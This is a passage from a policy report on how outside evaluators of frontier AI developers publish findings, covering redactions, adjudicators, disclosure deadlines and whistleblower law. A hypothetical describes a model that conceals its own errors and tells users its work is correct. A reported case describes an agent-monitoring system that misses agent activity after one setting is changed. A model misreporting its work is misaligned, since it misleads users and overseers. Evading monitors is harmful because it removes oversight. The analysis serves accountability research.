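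Companies have some reason to worry about who sees their secrets. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds that stake or has any control over Goodfire. Such ties are a reason to ask questions before choosing an evaluator, but they have little bearing on what the evaluator's report should contain.

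Personal data is easier to deal with. A transcript of a model at work may include a customer's medical question or an employee's private message, and the evaluator can remove names and other identifying details without weakening the finding. In a small team, even a job title can identify someone. The evaluator might then write "a member of staff", unless the person's seniority is part of the finding, for example if an executive ordered a monitor switched off.

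Legal privilege lets a client keep its lawyers' confidential advice out of court. A company can lose this protection by showing the advice to outsiders, so it often makes sense to withhold the advice from evaluators, as Anthropic does with METR. But in the United States the privilege covers only the advice, not the underlying facts. If a company's lawyers wrote a memo about a monitor that failed in March, the evaluator should leave out the memo but can still report the failure if the monitor's records show it.

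A company may also fear that the evaluator's work will be used as evidence against it. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest that evaluators agree to warn the company of any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. This would reduce the company's legal risk without changing the public report.

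The strongest reason to withhold a detail is that it could help someone cause harm. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators keep back test data on weapons and hacking, and their findings about jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). Secrecy also protects the tests, because high scores show little about a model's abilities if its developers trained it on published test questions, even by accident. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* still makes maximum transparency the default, and says evaluators should publish enough for others to judge the quality of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it.

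If the company can repair the fault, a delay is better than a permanent redaction because readers eventually get the whole finding. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents. Changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity and probably miss it. Another bug left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it, according to Charnock and colleagues. Many repairs take longer, but the company should have to say how long it needs.

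A company could reasonably ask an evaluator to withhold even the conclusion until the flaw is fixed, because an attacker who reads that "the monitor ignores any agent that changes one setting" knows what to try. Some dangers can't be fixed. If anyone can already download a model that helps people make a weapon, waiting 90 days won't make the instructions safe to publish. In that case, the evaluator could publish a general warning and give the details to a government.

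Companies know their systems well and will often be right when they point out factual errors. Correcting an error may take the evaluator a few days and a repeated test. If the two sides still disagree, the company can publish its objection, and readers can judge whether its reasons are specific enough to check, as they would with any disavowal. A company that could block whatever it considered mistaken could block almost everything, because managers can sincerely believe that any bad finding is a mistake.

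The last reason in the table concerns companies' participation rather than the contents of a report. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that admits evaluators risks embarrassment that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could lead fewer companies to take part, or lead them to give less access. A private assessment is still useful, since Anthropic could fix its monitoring bug whether or not the public heard of it.

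Suppose four developers would accept an assessment if they could veto the report, but only two would accept without a veto. Allowing the veto means all four learn about their faults, but the public hears mainly about the developers that did well. Without it, the public gets honest reports on two developers, and the other two go unexamined. Which arrangement prevents more harm depends largely on whether developers repair faults that no outsider knows about, and there is little public evidence on that.

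This argument may justify concessions made before an assessment starts, such as a narrower scope or a probation period for a new evaluator. It is a bad reason to delete a particular finding afterwards, because it applies to every unfavourable finding, and most strongly to the worst ones, which the public has most reason to know.

Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause as one possible compromise. The company could block the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. Readers could then treat the missing findings as bad news, as passengers would if they knew a ferry operator was hiding its safety score. The researchers prefer a guarantee that companies cannot block findings.

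### Rules that evaluators have proposed

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. These rules would give some signatories' employers more power and the companies less.

The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to release their evidence as well as their findings. A company would have a limited time to ask for redactions, and could ask only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. The letter does not specify how many days the company would have or who would decide whether an interest was critical.

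Small differences in such lists can matter. Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting a company redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, and ruled out removing a finding just because it was unfavourable. But a finding that would drive away customers is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense, so a company could use that ground to remove the kind of finding he wanted to protect. It would be harder to justify removing such a finding on the ground of "critical interests in intellectual property".

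The letter also asks companies to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ from those of other evaluators and of company employees. This right would be useful if, for example, a company's management rejected a finding that its own safety staff agreed with. Readers could then learn that the dispute was not simply between insiders and outsiders.

In October, METR published its own proposal for assessing the risk that developers will lose control of their AI. It covers whether incidents inside a company point to misaligned models, and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour; whether the company's agents could do serious harm undetected; and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Reuters reported that METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

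Readers need to know what the evaluator was not shown as well as what was redacted, because a note on redactions cannot cover evidence the evaluator never saw. A company could refuse to show the evaluator anything damaging and then redact nothing from the report. METR therefore also asked for better access. According to Mother Jones, it wrote that people running independent experiments should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying similar questions would.

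*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, is more specific about timing and recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company would have a limited period to point out errors and request redactions, and would then publish its reasons for declining any recommendation. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body, and eventually perhaps to a government.

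The letter and the paper largely agree on publication. Both leave editorial control with the evaluator and allow redaction only on narrow grounds. The letter lists those grounds more precisely, and the paper adds that evaluators should say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. METR's proposal also emphasizes telling readers what is missing. Neither the letter nor the paper names an outsider who could overrule a company's redaction.

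An evaluator may soften a sentence before the company sees it, and readers can't learn this from a note about redactions. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, partly addresses this problem. Under the provisions that Bak-Coleman quotes, the company must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist about each assessment, so readers can see some of the reasons they might have had for being lenient with a company.

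Bak-Coleman considers the standard full of loopholes. The checklist has a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation is simultaneously working for the company or a direct competitor, but it doesn't cover a job that ended last month or one that might begin next month. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November was discussing a job with the company, yet the team could correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR had not hidden the talks.

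AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts may cover job talks, but people are less likely to overlook a specific question about them. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar period. Bak-Coleman's other objection is that a company can influence a current report through the access it might grant later. This is harder to fix, because a checklist can reveal that dependence but not remove it.

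Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and report publicly on whether those claims held up. This might prevent some disputes. If a company has announced that its monitor catches 95% of forbidden actions, it can hardly argue that "we could not confirm this" reveals a trade secret.

### A finding that the developer wants removed

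Suppose an evaluator gives an unreleased model 200 programming tasks. In 12 runs, the model makes an error, mentions it in its private reasoning and then tells the user that the work is correct. The draft report contains three statements:

- The model concealed errors only after it had compressed its memory of earlier steps, using a method that the developer has never made public.
- It concealed an error in 12 of 200 runs.
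- Users cannot rely on the model to report its own mistakes.

The developer asks the evaluator to remove the memory method, the count and the conclusion. It says that the method is a trade secret, that rivals could use the count to compare the model with their own, and that the conclusion rests on confidential results. The contract determines what readers learn.

| Publication term | Memory method | Count | Conclusion |
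|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Redaction of any confidential information, with a right to describe it | Hidden, with a note | Hidden, with a note | Hidden, with a note |
| Redaction on narrow grounds, with a right to describe it | Hidden, with a note | Published | Published |
| Review and comment | Published, unless the evaluator agrees to omit it | Published after any corrections | Published, and the developer can reply |

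Under prior approval, the developer might let the evaluator publish only one sentence: "We tested the model on 200 programming tasks and shared our results with the developer." The sentence would be true, but readers might be worse off than if they had seen nothing, because many would assume the model had passed.

If the developer can redact anything confidential, the evaluator could write that the developer had removed a technical detail, a result and a conclusion, and that removing the result and the conclusion was unjustified. Readers would suspect bad news, since companies rarely remove favorable findings. But they would not know whether the model had lied or just written slow code, or whether it had done so in two runs or 150.

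The count matters because it lets readers calculate the failure rate, which is 6% for 12 in 200. If the tasks are a fair sample of the model's ordinary work, the true rate probably lies between about 3.5% and 10%, the 95% confidence interval. A software company that checks every line might accept that risk, but a hospital that relied on the model's own reports probably would not. If the exact count would reveal a secret, the evaluator could publish a range, and readers would still learn most of what they needed.

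If the grounds for redaction are narrow, the developer can remove only the memory method, and readers still get the count and the conclusion. Even this justified redaction can do harm, because another developer that compresses its model's memory in the same way will not learn that its model may have the same fault. The evaluator could reduce the harm by warning other developers to test for concealed errors during long tasks.

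Review and comment is most useful if the draft contains a mistake. Suppose the developer discovers that in three of the 12 runs, a broken tool had reported to the model that every test passed. The model had reason to believe it had fixed the error, so the evaluator reduces the count to nine in 200, or 4.5%. Under prior approval, the developer could have blocked the draft without explaining the mistake, and the evaluator would have kept believing the wrong number.

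But a right to comment alone does not protect the developer's memory method, so a sensible contract would also give the developer a narrow right to redact.

### The IMF's evaluation office

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends money to governments in financial trouble and advises them on economic policy. Its Independent Evaluation Office reviews that work. The office answers to the IMF's executive board, whose members represent governments, and is independent of the managers whose decisions it evaluates. Managers can comment on a draft, but the office decides what to change. Its reports normally appear with management's written response and a summary of the board's discussion. Management then prepares a plan for carrying out the recommendations the board endorsed.

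In 2016 the office examined the IMF's role in the euro crisis and recommended procedures to limit political interference in the IMF's technical analysis. Christine Lagarde, then the IMF's managing director, supported the principle but rejected the recommendation, arguing that the office had not shown its premise was true. The IMF published both the office's report and her response, so readers could compare her objection with the office's evidence.

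Picciotto argues in *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions* that an office inside an institution can be more independent than an outside consultant. Managers who hire a consultant control the fee, but they don't control the budget of an internal office that the governing board funds and oversees. The office's staff also know the organisation better. Picciotto considers disagreement over findings healthy, but warns that evaluators who set out to "name and shame" can lose access to what staff know.

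AI companies could easily adopt the practice of publishing a response. The developer in the invented case could print its objections beside the finding that the model conceals errors, so readers would not have to search for a rebuttal released weeks later. They would also see whether the developer disputed the finding or merely disliked it.

The IMF's arrangement would do less to settle a dispute over trade secrets, because the IMF's board is not mainly concerned with protecting a product from competitors. An AI company's board has a duty to the business, though Charnock and colleagues mention two bodies with more distance from management, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A published response also cannot replace missing evidence. In its 2016 review, the IMF's office could not find written records on some sensitive matters.

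### Disagreements with a departing auditor

Companies listed on US stock markets must have an outside auditor check their accounts. A company that dislikes its auditor's judgement can look for a more agreeable one, so the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those markets, requires companies to publicly explain any change of auditor.

The company must report the auditor's departure within four business days and state whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed. It must also describe any disagreement about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that was serious enough for the auditor to mention in its report if left unsettled. This requirement covers the last two financial years and the months since then. The company must then ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly. Investors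 can therefore read both sides' accounts, and the next auditor knows which issues to check.

A similar rule for AI would require a company that withdraws from an assessment to announce it and describe any serious disagreement, and the evaluator could correct that description. This would expose companies that withdraw after reading an unfavorable draft, which the terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report let them do in secret. Because the US rule covers disagreements over scope as well as findings, an AI version could also apply to disputes like the one between OpenAI and Apollo.

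But the rule takes effect only when the relationship ends, so an evaluator who gives way to stay would have nothing to report. The public might also learn only that the two sides disagreed about "the model's honesty", without seeing the count or the evidence. US listed companies obey the rule because the law requires them to have an auditor and the regulator can punish them for a false report. An AI company that invited an evaluator voluntarily has no such duty unless it accepts one by contract. The duty would fit well in a law that requires annual audits, like the one in Illinois.

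### Deadlines for software flaws

Researchers who find a security flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and set a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives the maker 90 days. If the maker releases a fix within that time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker has seven days to fix it.

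In 2025 Project Zero also began to announce, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product the flaw affected and when the deadline would expire. It gave no technical details. Users could then see that a report existed and ask the maker what it was doing about the flaw.

Under its 2025 supplier terms, OpenAI could block a report by not replying. A 90-day deadline would prevent this, because the report would be published even if OpenAI never replied. The deadline would also give the developer in the invented case a reason to start working on the concealed errors at once and to ask early for any redaction it needed.

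Some problems with AI models take more than 90 days to fix. A developer may need to retrain the model to stop it concealing errors, and may not know for months whether the new training has worked. Publishing the finding at 90 days could still be right, because people who use the model in the meantime can check its work more carefully. The deadline is less suitable for trade secrets, since a training method may be as valuable to a rival after 90 days as before. The deadline should therefore apply to the finding, with separate rules for the secret.

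Security researchers also have more freedom than embedded evaluators. They can often buy the software, find a flaw themselves and set a deadline without the maker's agreement. An evaluator who studies an unreleased model inside a company has usually promised confidentiality, so any deadline has to be in the contract from the beginning.

### A neutral person to rule on redactions

None of these three procedures would decide whether the developer was entitled to delete the count of 12 in 200. A neutral adjudicator could decide this by reading the unredacted report and ruling on whether each disputed passage fell within the agreed grounds for redaction. She would not rule on whether the finding was correct, which the evaluator, the developer and their readers would still have to judge.

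In the invented case, she would probably let the developer remove the memory method. She would restore the conclusion, because it reveals nothing about how the model works. She would also restore the count, unless the developer could explain what a competitor would learn from it besides the embarrassing fact.

An adjudicator appointed by the developer would have the same credibility problem as a redaction. The two sides could choose one together when they sign the contract, before either knows what the evaluator will find. If they could not agree, an outside body could choose from a list that both had accepted. A regulator could also appoint the adjudicator, as British financial regulators can for a skilled-person review, but companies may hesitate to show unredacted findings to a regulator's appointee.

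None of the agreements announced in the autumn of 2026 names an adjudicator with no connection to the company. The closest existing arrangement is Transluce's right to take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but that committee is part of OpenAI.

Suitable adjudicators would take some effort to find, because they need to understand the technology without having a stake in any developer, and many specialists have worked for one or hope to. A retired judge with a technical adviser might be easier to find than one person with both qualifications. An adjudicator would also be one more person who could leak a secret, but courts already manage that risk. Charnock and colleagues note that in US patent cases, experts read a company's source code on secured computers, cannot take copies away, and have every inspection logged. An adjudicator could read the disputed passages in the same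 way.

If evaluators report every quarter, a two-month dispute will make the report nearly obsolete. A contract could give the developer ten working days to list the passages it wants removed and its reason for each, the evaluator three to reply, and the adjudicator five to rule, for a total of less than four weeks. The evaluator could publish everything else after 13 working days, with a note on the disputed passages, so the developer could not delay the rest of the report by disputing one sentence.

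The contract also needs to say what happens if someone misses a deadline. If the developer doesn't give its reasons in time, the passage should stay in the report. If the adjudicator is late, the passage should stay out until the ruling, because nobody can take back a secret after publication, whereas the evaluator can still add the passage a week later. This argument is weaker if the developer is about to release the model, since customers may rely on the model before they see the withheld result, so the contract could require an earlier ruling in that case.

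The developer might refuse to show the adjudicator the passage, or might reject her decision. A contract could treat withholding the passage as giving up the objection. If the adjudicator ruled against the developer, the contract could let the evaluator publish without breaking the confidentiality terms. A developer that still feared serious harm could ask a court to stop publication, but it would have to convince a judge rather than simply delete the text.

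Without such terms, the adjudicator could do little more than publish her decision. She might write that two of the developer's three redactions had no adequate basis and that the developer had refused to restore the text. Readers would still lack the count, but they would have more reason to believe her than to believe an evaluator complaining about its own report.

Adjudication could also make companies more careful about what they show evaluators. A developer that expected to lose an argument over redacting a training record might refuse access to the record instead. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give evaluators specific reasons for refusing information, and an adjudicator could review those too. That would be harder than ruling on a redaction, for which she needs to know only what the passage would reveal. She would have to judge how important a record might be before the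 evaluator had read it.

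## Legal and financial protection for evaluators who dissent

An adjudicator can enforce only the terms a sponsor accepted, so an evaluator who could not get good terms must rely on the law and on money the sponsor does not control. The law protects evaluators most against government sponsors, because constitutions and official codes limit what a government may do to people who contradict it.

### Stanford University v. Sullivan

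In 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, looked for two universities to study an artificial heart device for five years, at about $1.5 million each. Philip Oyer, a Stanford surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost 20 years, applied. Under the contract's prior approval term, his team would have to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings, and a contracting officer, who did not need to be a scientist, could object. If the researchers disputed the objection, the same officer had another 60 days to rule on it. After that, only a court could overturn the decision.

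Stanford would not accept the approval term. The government withdrew its offer on 31 August 1990 and gave the contract to St. Louis University six days later, according to Stanford University News Service's *U.S. District Court Rules Against Censorship of Research Data* (1991). Stanford sued, and in September 1991 Judge Harold Greene ordered the government to award it the contract without the term (*Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan*, 1991).

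The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and Greene held that it covers scientific debate as fully as politics or art. The government admitted that it could not have imposed the term on scientists who took no public money. The question was therefore whether paying for the research entitled the government to control what the researchers said.

Earlier that year, in Rust v. Sullivan, the Supreme Court had allowed the government to stop staff at publicly funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. Greene had to follow that decision but found two reasons it did not settle Stanford's case. The clinic staff could still talk about abortion outside the funded programme, whereas Oyer's team could not discuss the project's results anywhere, even on their own time. The Court had also made an exception for universities, where the government may not attach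 vague or overly broad speech restrictions to its funding.

The approval term was vague. It let the officer block "preliminary unvalidated findings" that might lead people to wrong conclusions and endanger public health, or that might have adverse effects on the agency. Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was wrong, and whether damage to the agency's reputation would count as an adverse effect. A careful researcher who could not answer these questions would publish only what the officer had cleared.

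The government said it wanted to protect patients from false hope. Greene replied that only 20 devices would be available, under strict control, and that officials had no authority to "regulate citizens' hopes". He may have dismissed the worry too quickly, because early reports can mislead people who will never receive the device. But the agency could have published its own warning beside the findings.

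The ruling has several limits. Stanford did not challenge the restrictions on patients' personal details and proprietary information, so those remained. The decision came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it. Most importantly for AI evaluators, the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. OpenAI does not violate it by asking an evaluator to sign an approval term, however vague, and a court would normally decide any later dispute under contract law. If a federal agency hired a university to test AI models and demanded a veto, the university could use Greene's reasoning against the agency, but not against the company that built the models.

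Stanford was willing to lose the money and pay for a lawsuit, unlike Betty Dong's university, which left her to face the makers of Synthroid alone. But St. Louis University apparently did not object to the term, and a government that wants to restrict what researchers publish can often avoid court by finding others who will accept the restriction.

California's legislature has also tried to make public universities firmer with private sponsors. UC Davis' *State Resolution 66* describes a resolution against agreements that require an outsider's permission to publish academic research. The resolution allows exceptions for national security and, unless the research affects public health or welfare, for commercially valuable proprietary information. It is only advisory, so a university can cite it in negotiations but cannot use it to escape a signed contract.

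### British rules after David Nutt's dismissal

Britain's rules on scientific advice followed the dismissal of David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises ministers on drug law. In October 2009 he said in a lecture that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed him that week, writing that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy" (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*).

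Johnson had a point, because listeners may assume that the chairman of an official council is speaking for it. But Johnson could have asked Nutt to make clear that he was speaking for himself. Two council members had resigned in protest by 5 November (Corbyn, 2009, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*). The British Ecological Society's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* says the government then drafted a set of principles after pressure from leading scientists, including the president of the Royal Society.

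The UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) allows independent advisers to publish their research and speak to the media without the government's permission. They may also make their advice public when it contradicts policy, subject to normal confidentiality, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. The government should not criticise or reject advice before its publication. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and the government should explain its decision publicly.

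The principles don't cover civil servants or other advisers whom the government employs. One clause, which says that neither side should "act to undermine mutual trust", could have been used against Nutt. More than 40 eminent scientists asked the government to delete it because it was subjective. Corbyn (2010) reports in *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* that Lord Drayson, the science minister, kept it but said that anyone dismissing an adviser would have to identify a clear breach.

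These principles are rules of conduct, not laws, so their force depends largely on politics. UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009) records that a committee of MPs had asked for them to be added to the Ministerial Code, which sets standards for ministers. The code issued after the 2010 election included an instruction for ministers to have regard to them. An adviser who loses a post can raise the matter with the department's chief scientific adviser, who should take it to the government's chief scientific adviser if it is especially serious or they cannot resolve it. But the principles give no right to compensation or reinstatement.

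Later guidance places more limits on individual members. Under the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), a committee should normally publish its advice when it advises the government, and its report should explain any significant disagreement among members. But once the committee has reached a position, members should support it. A member who speaks to the media in a personal capacity must not comment on the committee's work. A dissenter can therefore put an objection in the report but has less freedom to argue for it afterwards.

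AI companies could adopt one of the 2010 principles with almost no downside. Under it, the British government should publicly acknowledge any non-disclosure agreement it asks an independent adviser to sign, and review the agreement regularly. A company could do the same without revealing any secrets, and readers would know that an evaluator had seen something and could not discuss all of it.

### Whistleblower laws and outside contractors

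An evaluator might want a law to allow publication, provide a way to warn a regulator, or prevent retaliation. Whistleblower laws mainly do the last two, and many protect only employees.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars companies that develop the most advanced AI models from using a policy or contract to prevent a "covered employee" from disclosing certain dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the term means an employee whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

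SB 53 almost certainly does not protect researchers at METR or Apollo from retaliation by OpenAI, because OpenAI does not employ them. It may not protect an OpenAI employee who confides in them either. The act covers disclosures to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem, and an embedded evaluator fits none of these categories. The OpenAI staff who believed they had lost their jobs over contact with evaluators might therefore have had no claim under the act, even if they were right about why they lost them.

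The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Alternatively, an employee can report a breach of the act, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk. A finding that a model hides 6% of its programming errors would rarely meet either test.

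SB 53 gives outside evaluators one reporting channel. Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to a digest of the act on the news site CalMatters. The state exempts these reports from its public records law, so officials might act on one without passengers, customers or other developers hearing about it. The channel does not cancel a confidentiality agreement the evaluator has signed.

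The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives contractors some protection. A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, without becoming liable under trade secret law. This protection does not cover publishing the secret or reporting dangers that break no law. A sponsor might still try to sue for breach of contract.

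New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers, not evaluators, to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. New York's general whistleblower law may be more useful to evaluators, because it covers individuals who work as independent contractors and have no employees. A freelance tester could therefore qualify, but an organisation such as METR could not, and its staff would be protected mainly against METR.

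The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, was written to cover independent contractors as well as employees. A law of that kind would still need to address retaliation against outside evaluators. A developer cannot dismiss METR's researchers, but it can decline to invite them back, and it would be hard to prove that an unfavourable report was the reason.

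### The European rules

European law gives outside evaluators more protection. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the act. The directive covers self-employed people, the staff of contractors and subcontractors, and organisations connected to the person who reports. People who report do not violate a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. No contract can waive this protection.

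A person may report a breach directly to an authority. They may usually go public only if they have already reported the breach and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They don't have to wait if the public faces imminent danger or the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach.

Suppose an evaluator learns that a developer told European regulators its model could not help design a weapon, although the developer's own tests showed that it could. The evaluator could probably report this under the directive. If the developer had reported its tests honestly and the evaluator merely rated the risk higher, there might be no breach to report, and the contract would still govern what the evaluator could publish. An evaluator in San Francisco might also struggle to use European law as a defence in an American court.

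Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models as part of monitoring after release. They also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find.

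In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or threaten the company with their findings, and they must follow its procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure amounts to review and comment with a deadline, since it cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would itself increase the danger. But these rules were written for monitoring models on the market, so they give an embedded evaluator no clear right to publish a finding about an internal model.

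Developers that sign the code also promise not to retaliate against workers who give regulators information about serious risks. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that breaks the promise could lose some credibility with the regulators who decide whether it has complied with the act.

### Laws that create auditors

Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the AI auditing laws that American states had recently passed as of October 2026. These laws give more detail about who may audit than about what happens when an auditor and a company disagree.

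California's SB 813 became law in September 2026. By 2028 a state agency must set up a process for designating "independent verification organisations", meaning groups with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. Each designated organisation must send an annual report to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These reports keep officials regularly informed, but an annual report is a poor way to warn them about a model that is about to go on sale.

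A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. An early draft summarised by LegiPlex would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and stopped audit firms from punishing their staff for whistleblowing. The whistleblowing rule would have helped a junior auditor whose boss wanted to soften a report, but not a firm whose client threatened to leave. The draft also barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, so registration could have added a legal duty of confidentiality to the contractual one. The legislature may have changed these terms before it passed the law.

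Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making annual audits compulsory. These will cover large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, and the auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Each developer hires its own auditor, so the independence requirement presumably rules out ties such as shareholdings but allows the audit fee. Kalkar and colleagues' summary mentions no right for the auditor to publish over the developer's objection. Because the audits are compulsory, a developer cannot respond to a critical report by giving them up, but it can look for a more lenient auditor the next year.

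Connecticut is trying a different incentive. Under a pilot programme passed in May 2026, companies that pass an assessment can use the result to support their case in a civil lawsuit. This may persuade more companies to take part, but it also makes a favourable finding more valuable to them, which puts more pressure on the assessor.

In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection is the most direct answer to the threats that Dong and Nancy Olivieri faced, since an honest assessor would have little to fear from a court. However, a company could not recover its losses from an assessor who was merely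 careless. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

Anthropic has proposed stronger publication terms than these laws appear to contain. In June 2026 it called for a law requiring developers to let independent evaluators review their risk reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The evaluator would read an unredacted report and publish a review, including whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate and whether the redactions were appropriate. It could not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or design, but could generally publish anything else. Four months later, Anthropic kept a veto over reports by its own first-tier evaluators, although the terms the committee quoted made no exception for new evaluators.

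The table compares what these measures give an outside evaluator. A dash means the table gives no term, though the law may have one.

| Measure | Status | Right to publish | Report to an authority | Protection from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Anyone may report a critical incident | Covers the developer's own risk staff |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | — | Annual report by designated organisations | — |
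| California AB 1405 | Enacted | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | — | — | — |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; in force from 2027 | — | Duty falls on the developer | Separate state law covers some individual contractors |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | In force | Only for breaches, usually after a report to an authority | Yes, for breaches | Yes, including contractors |
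| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes, for evaluators monitoring released models | — | Yes, for the same evaluators |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed | — | — | — |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | — | — | Immunity from most lawsuits |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

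A promise to have an external auditor leaves most of the earlier disputes open. The company could keep that promise in full and still choose and pay the auditor, limit the questions, and show the report only to its board, so that the public learned only that an audit had taken place. Kalkar and colleagues worry that endorsing self-regulation in this way will devalue independent verification. But a board can act on a critical report even if no law requires it to, and directors who ignored one might struggle to explain themselves after an accident.

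### A safe harbour for research

Many people test AI models under no agreement except the terms of service that every customer accepts. Those terms often forbid the tests that matter most, such as trying to make a model give dangerous instructions. A researcher who runs such a test can lose their account or, in principle, face a lawsuit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the tests. A company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal who types the same request, so the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, and that researchers who lost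 an account should have a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

Some companies already had promises of this kind for people who report ordinary security flaws, such as a way to steal customers' passwords. But these often did not cover tests of a model's behaviour, and some companies alone decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company that disliked a finding could therefore decide afterwards that the promise did not apply.

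The idea has gained official support since then. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting auditors only if they follow good practice, so that safe harbours do not excuse careless work. The promise in the EU's code of practice is the broadest that several leading developers have made, since it covers both lawsuits and account bans. But it protects only evaluators whom the developer accepts, not everyone who opens an account.

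A safe harbour does not release anyone from a separate confidentiality agreement. Suppose the ferry operator promises not to sue engineers who come aboard as passengers and measure how far the ship leans. An engineer who does so can publish her measurements, but if she has also signed a contract to read the maintenance logs in confidence, the promise does not let her publish the logs. Similarly, a developer's promise not to ban researchers who attack its public chatbot does not cover the internal records that an embedded evaluator agreed to protect. To cover them, the safe harbour would have to state that it overrides confidentiality agreements, and for which findings.

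### Who pays the evaluator

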